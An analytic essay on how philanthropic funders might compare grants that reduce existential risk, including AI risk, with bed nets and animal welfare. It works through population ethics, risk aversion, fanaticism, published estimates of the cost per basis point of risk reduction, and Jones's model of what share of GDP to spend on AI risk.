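Advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single system capable of managing the other risks. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote, but it is the one that matters most to an AI risk funder. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, considers the argument and points out that humanity would face the danger of building superintelligent AI mainly during the transition to it, whereas the danger of nuclear war returns every year. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent.

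Even a small chance that the risk falls permanently has a large effect on the count. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century, with a 5 percent chance that it then falls permanently to 0.01 percent per century and a 95 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent. Surviving this century is then worth about 505 centuries instead of 5, or roughly 5 trillion lives. The 5 percent figure is only a subjective judgement, but at 0.5 percent, survival would still be worth about 55 centuries. Thorstad's model is a sound objection to combining a high, lasting risk with a vast future, but it doesn't justify certainty that the risk will last.

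Calculations like Greaves and MacAskill's assume that if humanity avoids extinction in this period, it gets the average future, including the small chance of filling the galaxy. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* makes the related objection that the probability a grant takes from extinction may go mostly to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which the last human dies a few years later. Greaves and MacAskill answer that both extinction and survival tend to persist. Extinction certainly does, but whether survival does depends on the later risks in Thorstad's model. A funder who has already allowed for those risks should not reduce the count again for the same reason.

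### Losses short of extinction that may also last

The case for treating extinction as uniquely bad also assumes that humanity recovers from every other catastrophe. If a war killed half the population and the population later returned to its old path, most future people would be unaffected. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, tested this assumption against three economic models of how many children people have.

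In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land and income, so people have more children until the population recovers. In the social determinants model, families follow norms about how many children to have. A disaster that halves the population does not change those norms, so the population stays at half of what it would have been. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, survivors are richer and can afford more children, but their higher wages make time spent on children more expensive. Alexandrie and Eden find that, with standard parameter values, losses above about 13 percent of the population grow over time.

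They summarise each disaster by a ratio, the share of people lost in the long run divided by the share lost at once. If governments already spend on every risk until the last dollar does equal good for people now alive, this ratio tells a longtermist where another dollar does the most good. Extinction has a ratio of 1 because it removes everyone in both periods. A disaster followed by full recovery has a ratio close to 0. In the Barro-Becker model, the ratio is highest for a disaster that kills about 35 percent, at just under 2.4 according to a forum post on the 2025 version, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*

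The million-death attack would kill 0.0125 percent of the people now alive. How much worse extinction would be depends on whether the population recovers from the attack. If it does, and the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives is right, extinction is about 100 million times as bad. If norms fix family size, the attack also removes 0.0125 percent of every later generation, so extinction is only 8,000 times as bad, however long the future lasts.

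Alexandrie and Eden also describe an intervention that should have permanent effects in the Barro-Becker model. It combines saving a life with bed nets, which costs about $5,000, with adding the capital that an average person uses, about $40,000. The added capital keeps wages and wealth per person unchanged, so decisions about having children don't change either. Since the package costs $45,000, spending $100 on it permanently raises the population by about 2.8 parts in 10 trillion. If there are 10^24 future people, that comes to 275 billion lives, over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for preventing pandemics.

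The comparison with AI is much closer. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 of AI safety work reduces existential risk by one part in a trillion, which is worth 10^12 lives, or nearly four times as much as the package. Both values scale with the number of future people, so that number doesn't determine which is greater. The funder has to compare how much each changes the whole future, and both estimates are too rough for a fourfold difference to show which is better.

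Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their calculation literally, because it requires the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely and cloning or digital minds could completely change how populations grow. They also note that AI might make resources the main limit on population again, in which case population would recover after a disaster. The forum post adds that preparing for pandemics lowers the chance of both mild and extreme ones, so a funder can rarely buy protection against only one size of disaster. Alexandrie and Eden's result is therefore a weak reason to fund the package of nets and capital, but a better reason not to assume that only grants to reduce extinction risk benefit future generations.

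### How much each further life adds

Once a funder has decided whom to count, the simplest rule is that every life adds the same value. Being rescued matters as much to each person whether a thousand or a million others are rescued too, so twice as many rescues are twice as good. Alternatively, each further life could add less than the one before, or total value could approach a ceiling. Either view could provide an ethical basis for the flat responses in the bird survey, but its implications depend on which number the funder puts into the formula.

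Under a square root function, value grows at a falling rate as the number of people saved rises. If the funder applies it to each grant separately, a grant that saves 2,000 people scores √2,000, or about 44.7. If the same charity submits 2,000 proposals to save one person each, every proposal scores 1 and the total is 2,000. Twenty grants that save 100 people each would total 200. The same people survive in every case, so the total depends on how the charity divides its work into proposals. The funder would even prefer 45 grants that save one person each, with a total score of 45, to one grant that saves all 2,000, a preference that no theory about the value of lives can justify.

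Applying the formula to the world's population avoids the problem, because the total is the same however the funder divides its grants. The square root of 8 billion is about 89,443, and each additional life adds 1/(2 × 89,443), or about 0.0000056. For ordinary programmes, value is therefore almost proportional to the number of lives saved. Saving 2,000 people adds almost exactly 2,000 times as much as saving one, and even the loss of a million people departs from strict proportion by only about 0.003 percent.

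Extinction is different because lives become more valuable as fewer remain. Losing all 8 billion people loses the full 89,443 points, as much as losing 16 billion lives at the marginal rate. Extinction is then 16,000 times as bad as the million-death attack, although it kills 8,000 times as many people. In general, if value is proportional to N^e, losing everyone is as bad as losing N/e lives at the marginal rate. A funder who believes that each additional person in the world adds less value should therefore give extinction more weight relative to small programmes, whereas scope insensitivity leads funders to give it less.

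Uncertainty about the size of the future complicates the calculation. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of 10^24 future lives and a 99 percent chance of 10^14. If value is proportional to the number of future lives, the future is worth about 10^22 lives. If value is the square root of that number, the future is worth about 2 × 10^17 lives added at the margin, which is still vast but 50,000 times less. The difference arises because the square root gives much less weight to the unlikely, enormous future.

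Putting a ceiling on total value goes further. Suppose value equals C × N/(N + K), where C is the ceiling, N is the number of people, and K is 8 billion, roughly the present population. People alive today then account for half of the ceiling, and no future population, however large, could add more than the other half. But the formula also makes the value of saving someone depend on how many other people exist. In a world of 8 trillion people, saving a person would be worth about 1/250,000 of what it is worth today, even though that person would lose just as much by dying.

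### Aversion to risk

Economists usually represent risk aversion with a curved formula, such as the square root, that gives a loss more weight than an equal gain. Greaves and MacAskill argue that this strengthens the case for reducing catastrophic risk. They are right if the funder cares how badly things might go for the world and extinction is among the worst possibilities. If the future might contain enormous suffering, a risk-averse funder would also worry about that, and would put more of its money into improving the future than into prolonging it.

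Many donors also dislike the thought that their own grant will achieve nothing, which is a different aversion. Suppose a foundation that counts only people alive today can either save 100 people for certain or cut the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. The second grant saves 800,000 lives in expectation but has a 99.99 percent chance of making no difference.

Risk aversion can favor either grant, depending on where the foundation applies the square root. If it applies the square root to its own achievement, the certain rescue scores √100 = 10 and the extinction grant scores 0.0001 × 89,443 = 8.9, so it chooses to rescue the 100 people. If it applies the square root to the world's population, the extinction grant is worth 16,000 times as much as the rescue.

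The donor's version is hard to defend as a view about what matters, although a grant with an assured result is easier to check and leaves less room for self-deception. The people at risk have no reason to care which foundation made the difference. Suppose 1,000 foundations faced this choice, and each could remove a different basis point of the risk. If they all chose the assured result, they would save 100,000 people. If they all chose to reduce the risk, they would cut it by 10 percentage points and save 800 million lives in expectation.

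Greaves and MacAskill make a similar distinction about aversion to unknown probabilities. An altruist with this aversion should care about how uncertain the fate of the world is. The risk of extinction is already deeply uncertain, and they see no reason to think that a grant for preventing pandemics makes it more uncertain.

### Tiny chances of vast numbers

Making value proportional to the number of beneficiaries causes problems when the numbers are extreme. Greaves and MacAskill ask the reader to choose between saving a thousand people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough prize can make even the tiniest chance better than a sure benefit. If a funder held this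 view, applicants could win money just by claiming to help more people.

A ceiling on value avoids this. With the formula above, the gamble is worth at most half a trillionth of C, while saving 1,000 people for certain is worth about 62,000 times that. But Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show, in a paradox that Greaves and MacAskill describe, that ceilings have a drawback.

Imagine that a funder can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a gamble that is a tenth less likely to succeed but would save ten times as many. Most people would consider the gamble better. After about 260 such trades, the chance of success is around one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the final gamble is better than the certain rescue. A funder who rejects this conclusion must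 either deny transitivity or say that at some step, no prize, however large, could compensate for a slightly lower chance. Beckstead and Thomas call the second option timidity, and show that it leads to extreme caution in some cases and makes choices depend on events with no causal connection to them.

Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that accepting fanaticism is less bad than rejecting it. Anyone who rejects it, he says, may have to rank two present-day options according to what happened in ancient Egypt. Under the formula with a ceiling, for example, the value of a further life depends on how many lives the world already contains. If past people count towards that total, a funder would need to estimate the ancient population before choosing a grant. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism can end up turning down an option that they know they would prefer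 if they learned more.

His argument shows that every way of avoiding fanaticism has serious drawbacks, but it does not make fanaticism any easier to accept. Greaves and MacAskill call this one of the most plausible ways their case might fail. They favour accepting the large expected values, partly because people's intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable.

AI risk funders may not need to settle the matter. On Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious figures, $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, so $10 million from a foundation has about a one-in-ten-million chance. That is a tenth of the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, for which people wear helmets, but 100,000 times the chance in the one-in-a-trillion gamble. The worry is more serious when the case for a grant depends on both a small chance that the grant works and a small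 chance that humanity fills the galaxy. A funder can check for this by repeating the calculation with the restricted estimate of 10^14, or with living people only.

### Refusing to add small claims

Some philosophers object to adding up losses across people at all. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek considers a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He would toss a coin, because each of the six would lose only one life and nobody experiences five deaths. In his view, the five deaths are therefore not a greater loss than the one.

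The coin gives each person an even chance. But suppose the six had to agree on a rule before learning who would need the whole dose. A rule of saving the five would give each of them a five-in-six chance of survival, so each would have reason to prefer it. A foundation is usually in the same position, because it rarely knows whose lives its grants will save. Taurek's view also implies that a foundation should toss a coin between a grant that saves one person and one that saves 2,000.

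On a more moderate view, equally serious claims can add up, but no number of trivial claims can outweigh a grave one, so preventing any number of mild headaches could not justify leaving someone to die. Emma Curran applies this view to the far future in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) and argues that future people have only extremely weak claims to be helped by grants that reduce catastrophic risk.

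Suppose the $10 million foundation could buy bed nets that would protect 2 million people and save 2,000 of them, lowering each person's risk of death by one in a thousand. Spending the same money on AI safety would lower each person's risk by about one in ten million, a benefit 10,000 times smaller. If only the strength of individual claims matters, the foundation should buy the nets, even if AI safety would also help trillions of future people with equally small claims.

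Greaves and MacAskill reply that this would prove too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could offer any one other person only a tiny benefit, and the same is true of someone deciding whether to vote or to cut carbon emissions. Yet at least some of these people have a duty to act, and the most natural explanation is that the small benefits add up. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge a weakness that a referee pointed out in this reply. A foundation that chooses AI safety over a hospital full of known patients gives up the chance to save many identified lives, which nobody in these examples does. Bed nets are a less clear case, because nobody can say in advance which recipients they will save.

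Curran's objection is also stronger when the case for an AI grant rests on people who may never exist, whose claims are weak on many views, than when it rests on people now alive. Someone alive today could lose as much in an AI catastrophe as a child who dies of malaria, and their claim looks small only because the catastrophe is unlikely and the grant is unlikely to prevent it.

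## Estimating the benefit per dollar

To work out the benefit of a grant, a funder needs to know how many people would benefit and how much the grant changes the probability of disaster. The number of people alive is known fairly precisely, but published figures for the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point range from $1.8 million to $20 billion.

### The formula and its correction for failure and harm

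In expectation, a dollar benefits N × Δp people, where N is the number of people at stake and Δp is the reduction in the probability of disaster per dollar. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation. Each life saved then costs $1,250 if a basis point costs $1 billion, or $125 if it costs $100 million. If bed nets save a life for $5,000, a funder that counts only living people should prefer extinction risk research when a basis point costs less than $4 billion.

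This assumes that the grant works. It might instead achieve nothing, or make the disaster more likely. A fuller version is

Δp = q × [s × r − (1 − s) × h],

where q is the probability that the grant has any effect, s is the probability that the effect is good if there is one, r is the reduction in risk per dollar if it is good, and h is the increase per dollar if it is bad.

Suppose an applicant claims that its research would remove ten basis points for $1 billion, or $125 per life. The funder thinks the research has a 20 percent chance of having any effect, and that the effect, if there is one, has a 55 percent chance of being good. It also thinks a bad effect would be half as large as a good one. The expected reduction is then 0.2 × (0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 5) = 0.65 basis points, and the cost per life is about $1,900. If a bad effect would be as large as a good one, the expected reduction falls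 to 0.2 basis points and the cost per life rises to $6,250, which is more than the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

If a grant could do as much harm as good, it does more good than harm in expectation only if s, the probability that it helps rather than harms, is above 50 percent. If the harm would be twice as large as the benefit, s has to be above 67 percent. The number of people at stake doesn't change these thresholds, because it multiplies the harm as much as the benefit. Counting trillions of future people therefore makes a harmful grant worse, and doesn't justify a grant whose s is below the threshold.

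In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere suggests that the AI safety community may have done harm overall, because its warnings that AI could become very powerful may have attracted people who wanted that power for themselves. He points out that the rationality community, a movement that overlaps with AI safety, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success drew imitators.

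A funder could respond by supporting only work that seems unlikely to do damage, such as interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Sempere notes that this wouldn't prevent harm from the attention that safety research attracts. He also considers the possibility that this harm has already happened and further attention will add little to it. That is plausible now that AI is well known, but grants could still do damage in other ways, such as by making AI systems more capable.

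### How people arrived at a price per basis point

In November 2021 a researcher who writes as Linch asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much the movement should pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point. Linch answered $100 million to $1 billion, which Sempere describes as a gut feeling about the pool of grants. Linch was comfortable paying $100 million if the estimate of the benefit was robust, but leaned against paying $1 billion for now.

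Linch got these figures by starting from one project that people had recently become willing to fund, calculating the price this implied, and adjusting for personal optimism and for money that might arrive later. Linch added in September 2022 that there seemed to be more reasons to raise the figures than to lower them, and worried that too many large decisions would come to depend on them.

Eli Lifland converted Linch's range into $125 to $1,250 per life in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). A commenter objected that Linch had proposed a price worth paying, which doesn't show that any project can save lives at that price. The objection is correct, although experience with real grants may have informed Linch's proposal.

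Another answer to Linch's question shows how easily such estimates become circular. Its writer assumed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants, and calculated a price of $34 million to $340 million per basis point from that assumption. The writer admitted that this was the wrong method, since it turns an opinion about cost-effectiveness into a price without any new evidence. The overlap with Linch's range therefore only weakly supports either estimate.

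Lifland made a separate estimate for AI. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had suggested several years earlier that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1 percent. Lifland assumed that the spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion, and used Ord's estimate of a 10 percent risk from AI. One percent of that risk is ten basis points, so each basis point would cost $300 million, or $375 per life. It was unclear whether 80,000 Hours had meant 1 percent of the risk or a full percentage point, and the second reading would make the cost per life a tenth as much.

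Sempere wrote his study for SoGive, a charity evaluator, a few years before he posted it on the forum. He proposes that funders should eagerly pay $5.4 million per basis point of risk reduction. He based this on estimates that $3 billion to $15 billion was available for reducing existential risk and that the risk was 7 to 30 percent over roughly the next century. If the money eliminated the whole risk, each basis point would cost about $5.4 million on average. This figure is a target, not evidence that anyone can reduce risk at that price. It would double if the available money doubled, even if research became no more productive.

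His estimate for the AI safety community comes closer to measuring what money achieves. He assumed that the community had reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, that it had 300 to 10,000 members, and that each had worked for three to seven years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year. Dividing the cost by the reduction gave a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $26.7 million. He based his figure for the reduction on personal judgement and left out any harm the community had done. SoGive added that the community might be smaller than he thought and might have achieved more.

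The average price per basis point in Sempere's simulation is about $94 billion, far above the median, because the price becomes enormous in runs where the community achieves almost nothing. A funder who wants to maximise expected benefit should instead average the risk removed per dollar. In the simulation, $1 million removes 0.136 basis points on average, or one basis point per $7.4 million. The formula should use this average, but it depends heavily on the most optimistic runs.

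Even if the estimate for the whole community is correct, the average benefit per dollar probably overstates what the next dollar achieves. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* argues that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have, and suggests assuming that each doubling of effort removes a similar amount of risk. Suppose that, on this assumption, growing from one researcher to 1,000 reduced risk by 100 basis points. Another 100 researchers would then remove about 1.4 basis points, compared with 10 at the average rate.

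A commenter on Lifland's post expects the same pattern in spending. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion now, but a further point might cost $100 billion or more. These figures equal $100 million and $1 billion per basis point, so both ends of Linch's range could be right at different levels of spending.

In an interview published as *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a much higher price of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. The figure came from a study of faster research on new pathogens. Open Philanthropy chose this research because it looked reliable and could absorb a lot of money. The foundation regarded the result as conservative and thought that AI work was more cost-effective. At $20 billion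 per basis point, saving a living person costs $25,000, five times as much as with bed nets. Counting people from the next three centuries as well lowers the cost to about $5,300 per person, roughly the same as with nets.

*Introducing Impact List* describes a website that ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the expected effects of their donations. The site gives a more recent estimate for AI safety, which in 2026 was $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk, or $120 million per basis point.

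| Estimate | Price per basis point | Cost per living person saved | What the price represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere, eager funding | $5.4 million | $7 | A target based on available money |
| Sempere, AI safety community | $26.7 million (median) | $33 | Past cost divided by a guess at past benefit |
| Linch | $100 million to $1 billion | $125 to $1,250 | A proposed limit on what to pay |
| Impact List | $120 million | $150 | An assumption used to rank donors |
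| Lifland, AI | $300 million | $375 | An older estimate applied to a 10 percent risk |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI | $10 billion | $12,500 | A deliberately cautious illustration |
| Cotra | $20 billion | $25,000 | A conservative estimate for pathogen research |

The table mixes prices that funders might be willing to pay with estimates of what risk reduction costs. Only the cost estimates can go into the formula, and none of them is based on a measured change in existential risk. Sempere also proposes an upper limit of about $3 billion per basis point. He imagines 10 million to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 100% to zero, and divides their total wages by the number of basis points removed. A project that costs more per basis point would be less efficient than this imagined effort, which he takes as a sign of gross waste.

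### How likely is extinction from AI?

Lifland's estimate of $375 per life saved depends on how large the risk from AI is. If the risk were 1 percent and the same $3 billion removed a hundredth of it, saving a life would cost $3,750. If the risk were 90 percent, saving a life would cost about $42.

Ord's 10 percent estimate dates from 2020, before the AI systems now in use existed, and there is still no agreed figure. In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), the economist Charles Jones says that "we don't quite know what the risk is", but argues that even a 1 percent risk would justify measures that are large in economic terms. This is a good argument for spending something, but a funder comparing grants still needs to know what each grant would achieve.

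A higher risk does not necessarily make a dollar more effective. Someone who puts the risk at 90 percent because they think current methods of controlling AI will fail should expect more money for those methods to achieve little. Multiplying a pessimist's estimate of the risk by an optimist's estimate of the fraction of it that research can remove would therefore give a benefit that neither of them expects.

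### Duffy's comparison with bed nets and animal welfare

In 2023 Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied whether reducing existential risk is a good use of money for someone who cares only about the next few generations. She counted only people alive in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until the deaths of her possible grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren. She assumed that population and quality of life would stay close to present levels.

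Duffy compared twelve scenarios for a $100 million project. The scenarios differ in how likely the project is to have any effect, how likely that effect is to be good, and how much risk a success removes. In the scenarios with a 20 percent chance of any effect, a bad effect is 0.1 to 1 times as large as a good one, and in the others it is 0.1 to 0.6 times as large. She measured results in years of healthy life and estimated that bed nets provide 19.1 such years per $1,000.

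| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 |
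| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

Reducing existential risk does ten times as much good per dollar as bed nets if $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1.5 basis points ($670 million per basis point). Duffy treats differences of less than tenfold as too close to call because the estimates are rough. By that standard, scenarios 1 to 3 are comparable to nets and scenarios 6 to 9 are better. She considers scenarios 10 to 12 implausible because their risk reductions are larger than even optimistic researchers usually claim.

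Scenarios 9 and 10 show how much a funder's estimate can depend on the chance that a project fails or does harm. A successful project removes the same amount of risk in both, but the expected benefit is ten times larger in scenario 10 because the project is much more likely to have an effect and that effect is much more likely to be good.

The results for animals depend on how much an animal's welfare counts compared with a human's. Duffy used two sets of weights, one based on Rethink Priorities' research and one much lower. If hens can feel pain and pleasure, the first set gives a hen an average weight of 0.29 relative to a human, and the second gives it between 0.01 and 0.04.

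| Use of money | Healthy years per $1,000, higher weights | Healthy years per $1,000, lower weights |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns to free hens from cages | 1,132 | 73 |
| Reducing ammonia in shrimp farms (hypothetical) | 1,471 | 18.5 |
| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 38 | 0.5 |

The campaigns for hens do more good per dollar than scenarios 1 to 9 with the higher weights, and still do more than scenarios 1 and 2 with the lower ones. A funder that includes animals therefore has to decide how much each one counts, as well as estimate how many it would help. For hens, the choice of weight changes the result about sixteenfold.

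Duffy then repeated the comparison for funders who dislike risk. If funders are even slightly averse to their own money making no difference or doing harm, every scenario with a 45 percent chance of a bad effect is worse than spending nothing. Projects with a 90 percent chance of a good effect remain worthwhile when this aversion is low to moderate, but most of the plausible ones are no longer ten times better than bed nets.

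Work on existential risk does less badly if the funder gives credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened. At the higher of the two levels of aversion Duffy tested in this version, only two of the plausible scenarios, 6 and 7, still beat bed nets. If the funder instead wants to avoid the worst states of the world, work on existential risk gains value relative to the other causes, but not enough to change her main conclusions.

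Some of Duffy's assumptions favour existential risk work. In every scenario, the work does more good than harm on average and a bad effect is never larger than a good one, and even a 20 percent chance that $100 million affects existential risk is fairly high. Other assumptions, such as that health and animal charities do little harm, favour the alternatives. She also ignores diminishing returns and says that many of her inputs are guesses. The threshold of 1.5 basis points is therefore her most useful result, because funders can use it to see what they would have to believe about a project, and can replace her guesses with their own.

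### Why the probability can matter as much as the head-count

A tenfold error in the probability changes the estimated benefit per dollar as much as a tenfold error in the number of beneficiaries. For people now alive, that number is nearly certain, so almost all the error is in the probability. Sempere's most optimistic price, $1.8 million, and Cotra's, $20 billion, differ by a factor of about 11,000. That is more than the factor of 8,000 between the death tolls of a disaster that kills everyone and an attack that kills a million people.

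Suppose the security group could lower the probability of the million-death attack by one percentage point for $1 million. That would avert 10,000 deaths in expectation, at $100 each. Extinction research would be better at Sempere's median estimate of $33 per life, slightly worse at Impact List's $150, and far worse at Cotra's $25,000. Even if the foundation agreed about who counts, its choice of grant would depend on which of these figures it accepted.

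When a funder compares two grants that both reduce extinction risk, the number of beneficiaries cancels out and only the cost per basis point of risk reduction matters. When the comparison is with bed nets, a very large number of beneficiaries can outweigh the uncertainty about cost. With 10^14 future people, even $20 billion per basis point works out to $2 per life. The funder would still have to be confident that the grant lowers the risk.

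Sempere and Duffy also disagree about how much risk reduction money can buy. Sempere's figure of $1.8 million per basis point equals about 556 basis points per $1 billion, nearly the same as Duffy's scenario 11, which she considers implausible. His median, 37 basis points per $1 billion, is about five times the figure in the best scenario she considers possible. Their estimates differ partly because Sempere counted only the community's benefits, whereas Duffy subtracted possible harm.

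Many estimates may be too high. Lifland has seen people who work on AI risk claim that money achieves much more than he or 80,000 Hours had estimated. He discounts those claims, partly because believing in one's own work helps with motivation. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that funding newcomers to retrain for AI safety research carries a higher risk of self-delusion than improving vaccine manufacturing, because there are no established experts to defer to and feedback comes more slowly.

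A funder can't run a randomised trial to measure how a grant affects extinction risk, but can break the grant's path to impact into steps and estimate each one. Sempere suggests comparing people a fellowship barely accepted with people it barely rejected. If the two groups went on to do equally good research, the fellowship probably added little, however valuable AI safety research is as a whole. If the accepted group did clearly better research, that would be evidence that the fellowship helped, but the funder would still have to judge how much that research lowers the risk.

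### Whether short timelines make bed nets less valuable

Some people expect AI to cause extinction within a few years, which would reduce the benefit of saving lives in other ways. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that saving a life normally adds about 40 years, but would add only five if everyone were going to die in five years. If saving a life costs $5,000, the cost per added year would then be $1,000 instead of $125.

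The arithmetic is right if extinction is certain, but the effect is much smaller if extinction is only possible. With a 10 percent chance of extinction in five years, the person can expect to live 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 40 = 36.5 more years, a loss of about 9 percent. The chance would have to reach 57 percent for the cost of each year to double. Even the full eightfold increase is small compared with the disagreement about how much it costs to reduce risk by one basis point.

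The value of preventing extinction also depends on when it would happen. A 30-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 loses 45 years if the world ends in five years, but only 10 if it ends in 40. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that if the risk is lower now and higher later, reducing it is worth less on views that count only people alive today. If the risk is spread over a century, 800,000 lives per basis point therefore overstates the benefit to people alive today, since many of them would die of other causes first.

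Short timelines thus strengthen the case for AI safety on these views, as long as the grant can work in time. If a catastrophe comes in year five, someone who starts a four-year doctorate today would have only one year to contribute after finishing, so the funder should also lower its estimate of Δp. AI could also lengthen lives. A commenter on Lifland's post imagines people alive today living for an extremely long time if AI goes well, in which case a child saved from malaria now might gain far more than 40 years.

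## Setting the size of the budget

A funder that knows what a basis point of risk reduction costs still has to decide how many to buy, and the size of that budget depends on who pays. When a government protects its citizens, the beneficiaries are also the taxpayers, so more beneficiaries can contribute more money. If each citizen would give $100 to make a disaster less likely, the government of a country of 10 million can spend $1 billion, and that of a country of 100 million can spend $10 billion. But a foundation's endowment stays the same whether its grants protect a million people or 8 billion.

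### What governments pay to prevent a death

The value of a statistical life is the monetary value a government assigns to averting one expected death. Economists estimate it from what people would pay to avoid small risks. They ask people directly, or observe what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to avert one expected death, which is roughly the figure American agencies use.

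At $10 million per life, a US government that counts only the country's 340 million people could justify spending up to $340 billion to cut the risk of extinction by one basis point. The limit was only $4 billion for a foundation that counts all 8 billion people alive and could buy bed nets instead. The government's limit is 85 times higher, even though it counts about 4 percent as many people, because its alternative is to leave the money with American consumers, while the foundation could use it to save lives very cheaply.

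### Jones's model of AI risk spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) uses the value of a statistical life to work out what share of GDP a society should spend on reducing AI risk. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. Jones concedes that nobody has shown 4 percent was the right amount, so he also calculates what people should be willing to pay. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

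This would be the right budget only if money could remove the entire risk. Jones's model therefore includes the effectiveness of spending. A typical person has income y, spends x on mitigation (reducing the risk) and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as x rises, and V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives. The factor β discounts that value because it lies in the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar of consumption given up costs exactly as much as the added chance of survival is worth:

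u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

Economists call this the first-order condition. If s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, it becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low value for η and 1 percent for the risk:

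0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

To get a more exact answer, Jones has to assume how quickly the risk falls as spending grows. In his baseline case, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, according to his slides from August 2025. The best policy in the model is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would leave a risk of 0.67 percent. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption.

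| Assumption changed | Recommended share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people equal in number to the living also count | 29.5% |

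More effective spending can lower the recommended budget, because a smaller sum then removes most of the risk that money can remove.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

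### How the number of people enters the model

One might expect a larger population to change the recommended share, because the same research protects everyone and more people can pay for it. Jones's equation for the risk does include the population:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

In Jones's model, the initial risk is δ₀, money can remove a fraction φ of it, N people each spend x, and α measures how effective a dollar is. Because α is unknown, Jones sets the product αN by assuming what spending a year's GDP would achieve. The recommended share of income then doesn't depend on N, so it is the same for a country of 10 million and a world of 8 billion with the same income per person, although the world's budget is 800 times as large in dollars.

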